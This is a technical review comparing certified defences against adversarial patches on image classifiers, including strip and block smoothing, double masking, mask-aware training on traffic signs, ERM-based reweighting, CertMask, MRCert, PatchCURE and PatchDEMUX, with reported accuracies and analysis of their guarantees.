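The ResNet-50 trained on 19-pixel strips may also have been an unusually poor network. It certified fewer images than the much smaller ResNet-18, even though the larger network did better on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues report that ResNets severely overfit to the ablations unless training stops early. Either overfitting or a bad training run might explain the 8-point loss, and repeating the runs would help distinguish between them.

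On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy dropped steeply when Salman and colleagues widened the strips after training. Training a separate network for each width doesn't prevent the drop. Levine and Feizi did this and, against 5×5 patches, certified 58.1% of their validation images with 4-pixel strips, 54.4% with 7-pixel strips and 45.1% with 11-pixel strips. A 5×5 patch meets eight of the 32 possible 4-pixel strips, but 15 of the 32 possible 11-pixel strips. With 11-pixel strips, the winning class therefore needs a lead of about 30 votes out of 32, and a single wrong vote can be enough to lose the certificate.

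### Tall patches and wide patches

The strip certificate depends on the patch's width but not on its height. Each vertical strip runs the full height of the image, so a tall patch meets no more strips than a short one of the same width. A patch 224 pixels high and 5 wide meets 23 strips of width 19, fewer than half as many as the 32×32 square, while the same patch turned on its side meets all 224 strips.

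Block smoothing treats height and width alike. It leaves a square of side b visible and votes over every position of that square, which gives 50,176 votes for a 224×224 image. A patch h pixels high and w wide overlaps up to (h + b − 1)(w + b − 1) of the blocks, with each factor capped at 224. The next table compares the lead each method requires, as a share of all votes. It uses a block side of 75, one of the best that Salman and colleagues found for ImageNet.

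| Patch, height × width | Pixels | 19-pixel columns | 75-pixel blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 1,024 | more than 45% | more than 45% |
| 224×5 | 1,120 | more than 21% | more than 71% |
| 5×224 | 1,120 | impossible | more than 71% |
| 1×94 | 94 | impossible | more than 50% |

No image can have a column certificate against a horizontal line one pixel high and 94 pixels long, even though the line has less than a tenth as many pixels as the square.

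Metzen and Yatsura measured this effect on CIFAR-10 with patches covering 24 pixels. Column smoothing certified almost no images against patches 24 pixels wide and 1 high, or 12 wide and 2 high. Both results follow from the formula, because with 4-pixel strips the first patch meets 27 of the 32 strips and the second meets 15, so even the second requires a nearly unanimous vote. But BagCert's certified accuracy never fell below 40%. Since attackers have no reason to prefer squares, Metzen and Yatsura don't regard column smoothing as a general defence against patches.

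One BagCert configuration, with 7×7 neighbourhoods, was also close to the best at every square patch size tested and still certified some images against 10×10 patches. But against 2% patches on ImageNet, BagCert's certified accuracy was 22.9%, well below the smoothed ViT-Base's 38.3%.

Using horizontal strips instead of vertical ones moves the weakness from wide patches to tall ones, against which horizontal strips can't certify anything. It can also lower certified accuracy against square patches. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified 53.2% of validation images against 5×5 patches with columns, 45.3% with rows and 44.0% with blocks. On CIFAR-10, the gap between columns and blocks was much smaller, with 58.1% certified for columns and 56.1% for blocks.

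On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues found that block smoothing with ViT-Base certified up to 5 percentage points fewer images than column smoothing, even after a search over block sizes and spacings. A 75-pixel block leaves 11% of the image visible and a 19-pixel strip leaves 8%, yet both need about the same lead against a 32×32 patch (see the table). The base classifier therefore apparently recognises objects better from a full-height strip than from a somewhat larger square. Levine and Feizi found the same on MNIST, where strips gave better base accuracy than blocks with slightly more visible pixels.

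Neither group reports training a network on columns and then voting over rows or blocks, which would have tested transfer between shapes of visible region. Salman and colleagues also certified their block-smoothed networks only against square patches, although blocks should have the advantage against long ones.

The most general smoothing certificate covers any set of pixels. Levine and Feizi applied their earlier method, which keeps scattered random pixels visible, to attacks on any 25 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. It certified at best 13.3% of images, with 95% confidence rather than certainty. Dropping every assumption about shape therefore reduced certified accuracy by more than three-quarters, compared with what columns achieved against a 5×5 square.

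Masking defences can lose less accuracy to changes in patch shape when they guarantee only a warning. In a 2025 test of their detection method HiCert on 5,000 ImageNet images, Zhou and colleagues replaced one square patch with either an arbitrary rectangle or two squares, keeping the total patch area at 1%. They used the covering rectangles from PatchCleanser and left the other settings unchanged. Certified accuracy fell by less than 4% in both cases, and false alarms rose modestly.

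### Blank pixels and dropped tokens

Vision transformers certify more images than ResNets of similar size, in both strip-based and double-masking defences. One proposed reason is that a transformer can leave hidden regions out of its computation.

A transformer turns each tile of the image, commonly 16×16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token, which includes the tile's position. The later layers can work with some tokens missing, so Salman and colleagues deleted every token whose tile was fully hidden. A 224×224 image has 196 tokens, but a visible strip 19 pixels wide usually touches only 28 of them. A convolutional network needs a full rectangle of pixels, so the defender has to fill the hidden region, usually with black or grey, and the network processes that fill as part of the picture.

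Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed how much the filling can matter in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They removed 16×16 tiles from ImageNet images, blacking them out for a ResNet-50 and deleting the tokens for a ViT-Small. Neither network had trained on masked images. As they removed more tiles, the ResNet increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The ResNet's predictions often changed even when the least important tiles were removed first, and were largely unrelated to the image's content once a quarter of it was hidden. The transformer mostly kept its original label or chose a related one. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives further examples of masked images that a ResNet-50 misclassifies and transformers classify correctly.

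Deleting tokens can't be the main reason for the transformers' higher certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues found almost the same accuracy on ablated images whether networks skipped the hidden tokens or processed them all. In the double-masking experiments, the ViTs processed all the blanked pixels and still certified more images than the ResNets. Deletion also leaves some blank pixels, because a tile that is only partly hidden keeps its token. The 28 tokens for a 19-pixel strip cover 32 pixel columns, 13 of them blank. Deletion clearly increases speed, since smoothed transformers ran 6 to 22 times as fast as ResNets of similar size.

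Salman and colleagues' other explanation fits these results better. Each layer of a transformer can combine information from anywhere in the image, so the network can concentrate on the visible strip from the start. A convolutional network combines only neighbouring pixels at first and reaches further over many layers, mixing in blank pixels along the way. Earlier work cited in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that transformers could keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image blacked out, so they tolerate blank pixels even without deletion. However, no experiment here isolates the effect of attention.

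Training can close part of the gap. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the tiles removed at random, the ResNet changed its predictions far less often, while the transformer behaved much as before. This matters for certified defences because they nearly always train on masked images. It also matches the results with wider strips, where choosing the right training width helped the ResNet much more than the transformer.

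How a convolutional network handles the hidden region also matters. Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, which needs no retraining. Before each convolution, it fills the hidden area near the mask's edge with averages of neighbouring visible values to avoid creating a sharp artificial border. It passes the mask from layer to layer and leaves the hidden area out of the final average.

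With layer masking, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept more than 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of its 16×16 tiles removed at random. Averaged over all amounts of hidden area, its accuracy was 58%, compared with 24% for grey filling and 18% for black. The right masking method can therefore remove much of a hidden region's effect on a convolutional network. DeiT transformers were still more robust. Balasubramanian and Feizi suggest that better masking might help patch defences, but they did not test this.

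Their results also show that the pattern of the mask can reduce accuracy more than the loss of content does. With black filling, average accuracy was 18% when tiles were removed at random and 34% when the most important tiles were removed first. Random removal leaves scattered black squares that look like a maze or a crossword, whereas the most important tiles tend to form one solid region. With layer masking the order reversed, to 58% for random tiles and 48% for the most important ones, as expected if the network responded only to what was still visible. Certification masks are solid rectangles, so tests with scattered tiles probably overstate how much certification masks would reduce a ResNet's accuracy.

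Training with grey regions made a ResNet-50 much more tolerant of grey filling, but the network still used the mask's outline as a clue to the object behind it. This suggests that a network can learn to tolerate a mask's colour without learning to ignore its shape, so training on one shape may not carry over to another.

The starting weights also complicate the comparison of architectures. Salman and colleagues' transformers came from DeiT, whose training recipe includes image alterations that Balasubramanian and Feizi credit with making DeiTs more robust than plain ViTs. The ResNets started from standard public weights, so some of the transformers' lead may come from DeiT's earlier training. That training can't explain all the evidence, because Jain and colleagues used only the same basic crops and flips for both of their networks and still found a large difference.

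### Later voting defences

According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), a defence called ECViT builds on the smoothed transformer by training it in stages on smoothed images, so that it learns more from local detail without losing the meaning of the whole picture.

The 19-pixel strip has become a standard setting. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* uses it with a ViT to certify that the true label stays among the classifier's top few predictions on ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and a set of German traffic signs. In the 2026 MRCert experiments, Zhou and colleagues use the same width for the smoothing defence they compare with their own. They fine-tune a separate network for it because a smoothing defence takes a vote over predictions on strips of an image, while a masking defence classifies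 images with a piece missing.

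## Traffic signs: training on the defence's own masks

Road signs are a natural target for adversarial patches, since a sticker could mislead a car that reads signs by camera. In 2026, Saxena and colleagues applied double masking to photographs of German signs. It certified less than 5% of them with normally trained networks, but more than half with networks trained on pairs of masks from the certification grid. The researchers trained no network on any other masks, so the experiment measures the gain from matched training but not how much of that gain would remain if the training masks differed from the certification masks.

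### How one mask can hide a sign's meaning

The photographs come from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 26,640 training images and 12,630 test images in 43 classes. Saxena and colleagues used two convolutional networks. The smaller one, which they call the wide CNN, has five convolutional layers and 0.73 million parameters, and they trained it from scratch on 32×32 images. The other, a ResNet-50 with 23.6 million parameters, started from ImageNet weights and used 128×128 images.

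The attacker has one square patch covering 2.4% of the image, the same share as in the SVHN experiments. The patch is 5×5 pixels for the wide CNN and 20×20 for the ResNet. The usual formulas give a 6×6 grid of masks for both models. Each mask is 9×9 pixels for the CNN, hiding 8% of the image, and 38×38 for the ResNet, hiding 9%.

A mask's position on a sign matters more than its small area suggests. Speed-limit signs differ only in the digits in the middle, so limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same when the digits are hidden. When Saxena and colleagues applied a single mask to images given to the normally trained wide CNN, the error was about 3% for masks at the border but 50% to 59% for the four masks over the centre.

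Those four masks appear in 138 of the 666 pairs that certification checks, and one wrong label loses the certificate. The normally trained wide CNN certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test sample.

With the defence in place, the same network labelled 93.8% of clean signs correctly, so here too clean accuracy did not reveal the problem.

### Mask-aware training

Saxena and colleagues' remedy, mask-aware training, hides two of the 36 certification masks in each training image. The first mask comes from anywhere in the grid, with equal chances. Half the time, the second comes from the 16 masks in the grid's interior, and otherwise it also comes from anywhere. Training looks for the network weights θ that minimise

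E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E₍ᵢ,ⱼ₎ ℓ(f_θ(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y),

the cross-entropy loss ℓ averaged over the labelled images (x, y) and over the pairs of masks (i, j) that this rule draws. Training also changes each image's brightness at random and, for the wide CNN, shifts the image by up to two pixels.

The preference for the centre is fairly mild. It raises the share of training images with at least one of the four central masks to 27%, from the 21% expected if both masks came from anywhere in the grid. Saxena and colleagues report no run without the preference, so its contribution is unknown.

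The next table gives their results. The last two columns show accuracy on images with an actual adversarial patch.

| Network and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, with defence | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN, normal | 97.9% | 93.8% | 1.7% | 76.1% | 72.8% |
| Wide CNN, mask-aware | 97.3% | 93.2% | 53.5% | 70.0% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2% | 96.1% | 4.8% | 76.6% | 74.6% |
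| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9% | 93.7% | 60.0% | 80.7% | 85.7% |

Certified accuracy rose by 51.8 points for the wide CNN and 55.2 for the ResNet. With the defence in place, clean accuracy fell by 0.6 and 2.4 points.

All the figures come from the same random sample of 2,000 test images, so the higher certified accuracies are uncertain by about two percentage points either way. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown. If runs differed by as much as the two research groups' SVHN results, most of the gain on signs would remain, but the difference could easily hide the effect of a mismatch.

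The results on patched images are weaker evidence because the attack optimised each patch for 100 steps at one random location and targeted the network without its defence. An attacker who targeted the defence might do better. Even against this attack, adding the defence to a normally trained network lowered its accuracy, because the network mislabelled so many masked copies.

It is also unclear which signs gained certificates, because Saxena and colleagues don't report certified accuracy for each class after training. Speed limits make up a third of the sample, so a network could certify 60% of it without certifying any speed-limit signs. That extreme is unlikely, because they report that mask-aware training removed the wide CNN's high error under single central masks.

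Training may be unable to fix some of the remaining failures, because the visible part of the sign doesn't identify it. *RED* (Yang, 2024) tested sign classifiers on small visible regions of GTSRB images. Accuracy was 48% with 13% of the image visible, 71% with 20% and 95% with 40%. Yang then redesigned the signs in simulation, giving each class its own background of coloured squares. With a 3×3 background and 20% of the image visible, accuracy rose from 71% to 98%. The improvement suggests that a sign's design limits how well a classifier can recognise it from one part, although these are not certified accuracies and certification masks leave far more of the image visible.

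### The baseline without Cutout

Saxena and colleagues call their normally trained networks "original PatchCleanser", but PatchCleanser's default training recipe includes Random Cutout, as they mention in their review of earlier work. Their baseline had only the brightness changes and, for the wide CNN, the small shifts. They therefore compared training with masks to training without any, and the 50-point gains can't be credited to the choice of masks.

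In terms of the share of the gain kept, this experiment supplies the denominator and lacks the numerator, the reverse of the PatchCleanser experiments.

SVHN gives some idea of what generic masks might do on signs, because house numbers also depend on small digits in the middle of the picture, and the patch size and grid were the same. On SVHN, Random Cutout raised the certified accuracy of Xiang and colleagues' ResNet from almost zero to about 65%. A network with certified accuracy near zero therefore doesn't necessarily need to train on the certification masks to improve.

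In Saha and colleagues' tests, training with random pairs of masks from the 6×6 grid did worse than Random Cutout. This method amounts to mask-aware training without the preference for the centre.

Random Cutout would also hide the middle of a sign quite often. Scaled to a 32×32 image, its two squares would each be about 18 pixels wide. At least one of them would completely cover the area under any given central mask in about 16% of training images, while mask-aware training picks that mask in about 7%. Random Cutout might therefore do as well on signs as mask-aware training, or better. But its large squares could hide so much of a sign that the network learns less from each image.

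Saxena and colleagues also certified each network with only one grid, against one patch size. On the 32×32 images, the 3×3 grid for the same patch would need 14×14 masks, each covering 19% of the image. These masks would hide more of the digits, and nobody has reported how well the trained networks would perform with them.

### Low average error without certificates

Mask-aware training minimises the average loss over pairs of masks, while certification depends on the worst pair. A network that mislabels one of the 666 masked copies of each image classifies 99.8% of the copies correctly but certifies none of the images.

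If some network can label every copy of every training image correctly, the two goals agree, because an average error of zero means every copy is labelled correctly. The goals can conflict when no available network can do this, as is probably the case for signs with hidden digits.

A small example has four signs (stop, give-way, priority-road and a 30 speed limit) and four masks. One mask hides the left half of the sign's middle, another hides the right half, and the other two hide parts of the top and bottom edges. The masks are applied in pairs, and a mask can be paired with itself, so there are ten pairs and 40 masked copies of the four signs.

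Suppose training can produce only two classifiers. Classifier A uses the middle of the sign and is right as long as half of that area is visible, so it fails only on the one pair of masks that hides both halves. Classifier B uses the outline, which no pair of masks hides completely. The octagon, the downward triangle and the diamond each identify one sign, but B labels every round sign as a 50 limit, so it gets all ten copies of the 30 sign wrong.

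| Sign | Errors by A, out of 10 | Certified with A? | Errors by B, out of 10 | Certified with B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Give way | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
| Priority road | 1 | No | 0 | Yes |
| 30 limit | 1 | No | 10 | No |
| All four | 4 of 40 (10%) | 0 of 4 | 10 of 40 (25%) | 3 of 4 |

Minimising the average error selects A, which certifies none of the four signs. B makes more than twice as many errors but certifies three signs, because all its errors fall on the fourth. Real training minimises cross-entropy instead of the number of errors, but cross-entropy is also an average, so minimising it can also select the network that certifies fewer signs.

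### Reweighting the masks

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues identified this problem in PatchCleanser's training in their 2023 paper *Certifiable (Multi)Robustness Against Patch Attacks Using ERM*, later retitled *Agnostic Multi-Robust Learning Using ERM*. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a given class, the classifier with the lowest average error on the training examples. An ERM oracle is a procedure that always finds this classifier, however the examples are weighted.

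Their solution calls the oracle repeatedly and changes the weights between calls, following an algorithm that Feige, Mansour and Schapire published in 2015.

1. Give all masked copies of an image equal weight.
2. Ask the oracle for the classifier with the lowest weighted error.
3. Raise the weight of every copy that this classifier gets wrong, then rescale the weights so that each image counts as much as before.
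4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then label new images by a majority vote of all the classifiers found.

In the example, suppose step 3 doubles the weight of each wrong copy. A's weighted error rises from 10% in the first round to 18% in the second and 31% in the third, because the one copy of each sign that A gets wrong keeps gaining weight. B's error stays at 25% however the weights are distributed within each sign, because B gets every copy of the 30 sign wrong and every other copy right. The oracle therefore returns A in the first two rounds and B in every later round. After five rounds, B has three of the five votes, and the majority vote certifies three signs.

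*Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning* (2018) describes this procedure as a game. An adversary distributes weight over the altered copies of each image, and the learner responds with a mixture of classifiers. The adversary puts more weight on the copies the learner gets wrong, so the learner has to do well on the worst copies as well as on average. The paper also extends the algorithm from two classes to many, which traffic signs would require.

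Greedy Cutout is a practical way to pursue the same goal with a single network, since it trains on approximately the worst pair of masks for each image. Mask-aware training moves only slightly in this direction, because its preference for the centre is a fixed weighting, chosen by hand and the same for every image.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let OPT be the smallest share of images that any single classifier in the class mislabels under at least one pair of masks. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that, with enough training images and rounds, the majority vote is very likely to fail in this way on at most 2·OPT + ε of new images from the same source, where ε is a margin the developer chooses. Its certified robust accuracy is therefore at least 1 − 2·OPT − ε.

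The factor of two comes from the majority vote. An image is lost if the vote is wrong on any of its copies, which means at least half of the classifiers are wrong on that copy. The algorithm keeps the share of classifiers that are wrong on an image's worst copy, averaged over all images, close to OPT. Since this share is at least one half for every lost image, the share of lost images is at most about twice OPT.

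The guarantee is weak when OPT is large. If the best possible ResNet-50 certified 60% of signs, OPT would be 40%, and the theorem would guarantee only 20% minus ε. If the best network certified half of the signs or fewer, the theorem would guarantee nothing. The algorithm may do much better, as in the example, where OPT is 25% and the vote loses only 25% of the signs.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. For k masked copies of each image, the proof uses 32 ln(k)/ε² rounds, each of which trains a new classifier. With 666 copies and ε = 0.1, that is roughly 20,000 rounds. The oracle is also an idealisation. According to *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), implementing one is NP-hard in the worst case even for linear classifiers, so no known method is efficient on every problem. Ahmadi and colleagues call their algorithm a theoretical proof of concept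 and do not firmly recommend combining many neural networks in this way.

They also extend the method to groups of images, which could matter for speed limits. An outer loop gives more weight to groups with many failures, so that a good average can't hide a group that the classifier almost never certifies. On the training images, each group's failure rate is at most twice the lowest achievable worst-group failure rate, plus a margin. This guarantee is also empty if no classifier can certify at least half of the images in every group, including the speed-limit signs.

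Both guarantees apply to new images, but only for the set of masks used in training, so they can't be used to predict how well a network trained on one grid will transfer to another. A defender could include squares, strips or several grids in that set, because the proof doesn't depend on the masks' shape. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) states a version for arbitrary sets of alterations.

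To get a guarantee for both the 3×3 and the 6×6 grid, the defender would train on the pairs from both. That makes at most 711 masked copies of each image instead of 666, and raises the number of rounds by only about 1%. The effect on accuracy may be greater. A classifier must be right on more copies of each image, so OPT can only stay the same or rise.

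## CertMask, MRCert and PatchDEMUX: changing the certification procedure

A network trained on masked images can also be used with certification procedures other than ordinary double masking. Training normally hides at most two regions of an image. CertMask checks the network with fewer masks than this, one at a time, while MRCert uses up to four at once. PatchDEMUX keeps the usual pairs of masks but repeats the check for every kind of object an image might contain.

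### CertMask's single round

Lyu and colleagues published CertMask at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026. They designed it to avoid double masking's second round, which checks pairs of masks and so makes the number of predictions grow with the square of the number of masks. CertMask places its masks so that at least k of them each hide the whole patch, wherever it lies. It classifies each copy of the image with one mask applied once, then chooses a label.

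1. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly k times, it returns that label.
3. Otherwise, it returns the most common label.

The reasoning behind the exact count is that the k copies without the patch should all get the true label.

To hide each patch k = a × b times, CertMask places masks of side M closer together than a single covering would need, by a factor of a horizontally and b vertically. Masks that run off one edge continue from the opposite edge. For a patch of side p in an image L pixels wide and high, the number of masks is at least

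⌈aL / (M − p)⌉ × ⌈bL / (M − p)⌉.

The main experiments use k = 3 × 2 = 6. With 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch (2% of the image), the formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Double masking with the 6×6 grid needs 666 predictions to certify an image, and only 36 to label one when all the first-round predictions agree. The number of predictions CertMask needs grows more slowly as masks are added, but at these settings it is higher than for double masking.

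### Detection, not recovery

Lyu and colleagues count an image as certified if their procedure verifies that no allowed patch changes the prediction, but they don't write out the condition the labels must meet. Their four theorems are purely geometric. They concern when a mask hides a patch, the minimum number of masks a covering needs, and how close one of their layouts comes to that minimum.

The condition that fits the method is one-mask correctness, meaning F(x ⊙ m) = y for every mask m in the set. One of the paper's experiments supports this reading. It reaches k = 6 by using each mask of a simple grid six times. On ImageNet, the ViT's clean and certified accuracies were 82.0% and 78.6%, the same as with k = 1. Identical masks produce identical labels, so repeating them can't change the result of a one-mask check.

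One-mask correctness does not prove that CertMask returns the right label. For example, a picture of a dog might pass the check with 12 masks and k = 2. The attacker then adds a patch that two of the masks hide, and the two copies with those masks get the label "dog". The other ten copies still contain some of the patch, and the check does not limit which labels the attacker can produce on them.

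| Attacker's result on the ten other copies | "Dog" labels | "Cat" labels | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" on all ten | 2 | 10 | Dog |
| "Cat" on nine, "dog" on one | 3 | 9 | Cat |
| "Cat" on two, "dog" on eight | 10 | 2 | Cat |

CertMask handles the attack in the top row, but the attacker can defeat CertMask by changing fewer labels. In the bottom row, "cat" wins with two of the 12 labels because it appears exactly k times.

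A better voting rule would not solve the problem. Suppose the network outputs "dog" under masks 1 and 2 and "cat" under masks 3 and 4. The picture could be a dog with a patch that masks 1 and 2 each cover, or a cat with a patch that masks 3 and 4 each cover. Both clean pictures can pass the one-mask check, and the attacker can produce the same 12 labels from either, so any rule that uses only those labels must get one of the pictures wrong. Double masking avoids this by also applying masks 1 and 3 together, which removes the patch in either case. A particular network might resist such attacks, but a certificate would have to prove that it does.

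One-mask correctness does prove detection. If an image passes the check, at least one masked copy of any patched version gets the true label, so a unanimous label must be right. A defender who returns unanimous labels and raises an alarm otherwise would never accept a wrong label for that image. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction in their account of masking defences, where one mask is enough for a warning but two are needed to recover the label.

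### Reading CertMask's numbers

The next table shows the reported certified accuracies on ImageNet, with the mask side length in brackets. CertMask's figures are best read as detection rates, while PatchCleanser's are for recovery.

| Network | Patch area | CertMask, one mask | PatchCleanser, two masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 1% | 72.2% (32) | 58.4% (56) |
| ResNet | 2% | 69.8% (48) | 53.0% (64) |
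| ResNet | 3% | 68.5% (56) | 50.0% (69) |
| ViT | 1% | 77.6% (32) | 66.4% (56) |
| ViT | 2% | 75.5% (48) | 62.1% (64) |
| ViT | 3% | 74.0% (56) | 59.0% (69) |

CertMask's test is easier to pass than double masking's and proves less, because one 48-pixel mask hides 4.6% of the image, while two 64-pixel masks can hide 16%. The ViT's 13.4-point lead against 2% patches is therefore not evidence that CertMask recovers more labels, and neither is its 10.6-point lead over a ViT trained with multi-size Greedy Cutout, which certified 64.9% with double masking. For the ViT, CertMask's certified accuracy is 9.0 points below its clean accuracy, close to the 9.1-point gap for the best earlier detection method in the HiCert experiments.

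PatchCleanser already uses fixed masks for certification, although Lyu and colleagues credit some of the gain to replacing its "randomized masking" with fixed masks. They also write that a larger k strengthens the guarantee, but detection needs only one mask that hides the patch, and extra masks only give the network more chances to fail. As k rose from 1 to 6, the ViT's certified accuracy against 3% patches fell from 78.6% to 74.0%.

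The results still measure how well a network tolerates single masks. Lyu and colleagues trained with PatchCleanser's recipe of two random 128-pixel squares, then certified with smaller masks. With masks of 56, 88 and 120 pixels a side, the ResNet certified 68.5%, 61.4% and 54.3% of ImageNet images. Its clean accuracy fell only from 81.7% to 79.5%.

Certified accuracy therefore fell as the masks approached the size of the training squares, as it did with double masking. A likely cause is the growth in the hidden area, from 6% of the image to 29%. The number of masks can't explain the fall. If the patch stayed at 39 pixels, the formula gives 1,080, 140 and 54 masks for the three sizes, so the network failed on more images even though it had far fewer masked copies to classify. Lyu and colleagues didn't train a network on the certification masks, so we can't tell how much of the gain was kept.

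They report that the ViT certifies about 67% of images against patches 130 pixels wide, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. A mask that hides such a patch must be at least 130 pixels wide, yet the same network certified only about 62% of images with 120-pixel masks.

### PatchCURE: masking features instead of pixels

MRCert uses a network and training scripts from *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a faster version of double masking. Double masking is slow because it runs the whole network on every masked copy of the image. *PatchCURE* splits the network in two and runs the early layers only once, on the unmasked image. Each feature these layers produce depends on only a small region of the image, called its receptive field, so a patch can corrupt only some of the features. The defence then masks groups of features instead of pixels, and runs only the later layers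 on each masked copy.

Along one axis, a patch p pixels wide can affect at most ⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉ features, where each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields are s pixels apart. The masks have to be at least that many features wide. The same formula applies to the strips used in smoothing.

In PatchCURE, the point where the developer splits the network determines the balance between speed and accuracy. The fastest versions run about as fast as an undefended network and certify at least 18 percentage points more ImageNet images than earlier fast defences. With no early part, PatchCURE is the same as PatchCleanser.

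Zhou and colleagues used a PatchCURE vision transformer labelled 14×1, split in the middle of its 12 layers. The label suggests that each receptive field is a column of 14 tiles, 16 pixels wide and as tall as the image. By the formula, a 16-pixel patch then corrupts up to two of the 14 columns, a 32-pixel patch up to three and a 48-pixel patch up to four. This fits their report that the network can't certify any image against two 48-pixel patches. The two-patch check applies four masks together, and four masks of four columns each can hide all 14 columns.

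### MRCert: three and four masks

Ordinary double masking can recover the label of a patched image but can't certify the image when it arrives. MRCert, which adds that certificate, assumes that each incoming image is clean or has one patch, and searches for a label in four steps.

1. If every two-masked copy gets the same label as the unmasked image, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and return that label.
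3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same under any two further masks, and return that label.
4. If all this fails, return the label of the unmasked image.

Certification needs one more mask. A label from step 1 gets a certificate if it also holds under every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 gets one if it holds under its own mask and any three others. Labels from the last two steps never get a certificate.

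The certificate means that no single patch-sized change to the incoming image would alter the returned label. Undoing the attack is one such change, so the clean original must have the same label. To certify an image that already carries a patch, MRCert has to allow for a second patch, so it needs four masks, as PatchCleanser does for two patches.

Zhou and colleagues also define a round-trip certificate for clean test images. If the network classifies a clean image correctly under every combination of four masks, MRCert will return the correct label for every version of that image with one patch and will certify each version.

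The training scripts use only images with one or two masks, so both new checks involve masking that the training did not cover. Zhou and colleagues applied PatchCURE and MRCert to the same fine-tuned network. In the next table, the number of hidden columns comes from the formula above, and the table's last three columns give certified accuracy.

| Patch side | Masks at once | Most columns hidden, of 14 | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
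|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 (PatchCURE) | 4 | 63.5% | 97.2% | 90.0% |
| 16 | 3 (MRCert) | 6 | 57.8% | 95.7% | 86.2% |
| 16 | 4 (round trip) | 8 | 38.7% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| 32 | 2 (PatchCURE) | 6 | 53.4% | 93.7% | 80.9% |
| 32 | 3 (MRCert) | 9 | 39.5% | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| 32 | 4 (round trip) | 12 | 15.6% | 66.7% | 28.2% |

On ImageNet, going from two masks to four lowers certified accuracy by 24.8 points for the smaller patch and 37.8 for the larger. Some loss is unavoidable because any image that passes with four masks also passes with three and two.

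Most of the drop seems to come from how much the masks hide. Three masks for the 16-pixel patch can together hide six columns, as can two masks for the 32-pixel patch. The three narrow masks gave higher certified accuracy on all three image sets, although training never hid three regions. This comparison assumes that Zhou and colleagues used the same network for both patch sizes.

Accuracy was 0.8 to 4.1 points lower with four narrow masks than with three wide ones on every image set, even though the four narrow masks hide at most eight columns and the three wide ones at most nine. Training on too few masks could explain part of the difference, and the larger number of mask combinations could explain the rest.

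PatchCleanser's ViT lost less with four masks. It certified 45.8% of ImageNet images against two patches each covering 1% of the image, while the MRCert network certified 38.7% against patches half that size. PatchCleanser's four squares hid at most 32% of the image, compared with 57% for eight full-height columns. Both networks were trained with at most two regions hidden.

A network trained on three or four masks would show how much of the loss is due to the training. Zhou and colleagues did not train one, but they suggest that a specialised method such as Greedy Cutout might improve their results.

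They also attacked 500 images from each set with patches aimed at the undefended network. With 16-pixel patches on ImageNet, MRCert returned the right label for 62.4% of the patched images, and PatchCURE for 67.6%. Among the patched images that the undefended network mislabelled, MRCert recovered and certified the right label for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. The extra masks thus allow MRCert to certify patched images, but it returns fewer right labels.

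### PatchDEMUX: a separate check for each object

A multi-label classifier predicts all the classes present in a photograph, such as dog, bicycle and person. PatchDEMUX, which Jacob and colleagues presented at CVPR 2025, treats each class as a separate yes-or-no prediction and applies double masking to each one. Running the network once on a masked copy gives predictions for all the classes, so the defence doesn't need a separate run for each class.

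If double masking certifies that a class is present, no patch can hide it. A present class without a certificate counts as a possible miss, and an absent class without one as a possible false alarm. With T certified objects, N possible misses and P possible false alarms,

certified recall = T / (T + N) and certified precision = T / (T + P).

Certified precision and recall are lower bounds on what the defence achieves under any allowed attack. Jacob and colleagues vary the score above which the network reports an object, plot precision against recall, and summarise the curve as average precision.

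For a single patch, PatchDEMUX tightens the bound by using the patch's location. If a class gets the right answer under mask m combined with every other mask, no patch inside m can change that answer. The certifier counts the classes at risk under each mask and uses the highest count. For example, a patch in the bottom left corner might make the classifier miss the dog and the bicycle, while only a patch near the top could make it miss the people. The basic method counts three possible misses, but the location-aware method counts two because no single patch can cause all three.

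Jacob and colleagues compared four kinds of training for a ViT on MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with 80 object classes. They certified every network with the 6×6 grid against a 2% patch. By the usual formulas, the masks for 384-pixel images are 109 pixels wide in the 6×6 grid and 164 in the 3×3 grid. Random Cutout training used two squares, each covering up to a quarter of the image.

| Training | Clean average precision, with defence | Certified average precision | Certified, using patch location |
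|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 83.8% | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Random Cutout | 85.0% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| Greedy Cutout, 6×6 | 85.3% | 41.8% | 44.9% |
| Greedy Cutout, 3×3 | 85.3% | 42.1% | 45.1% |

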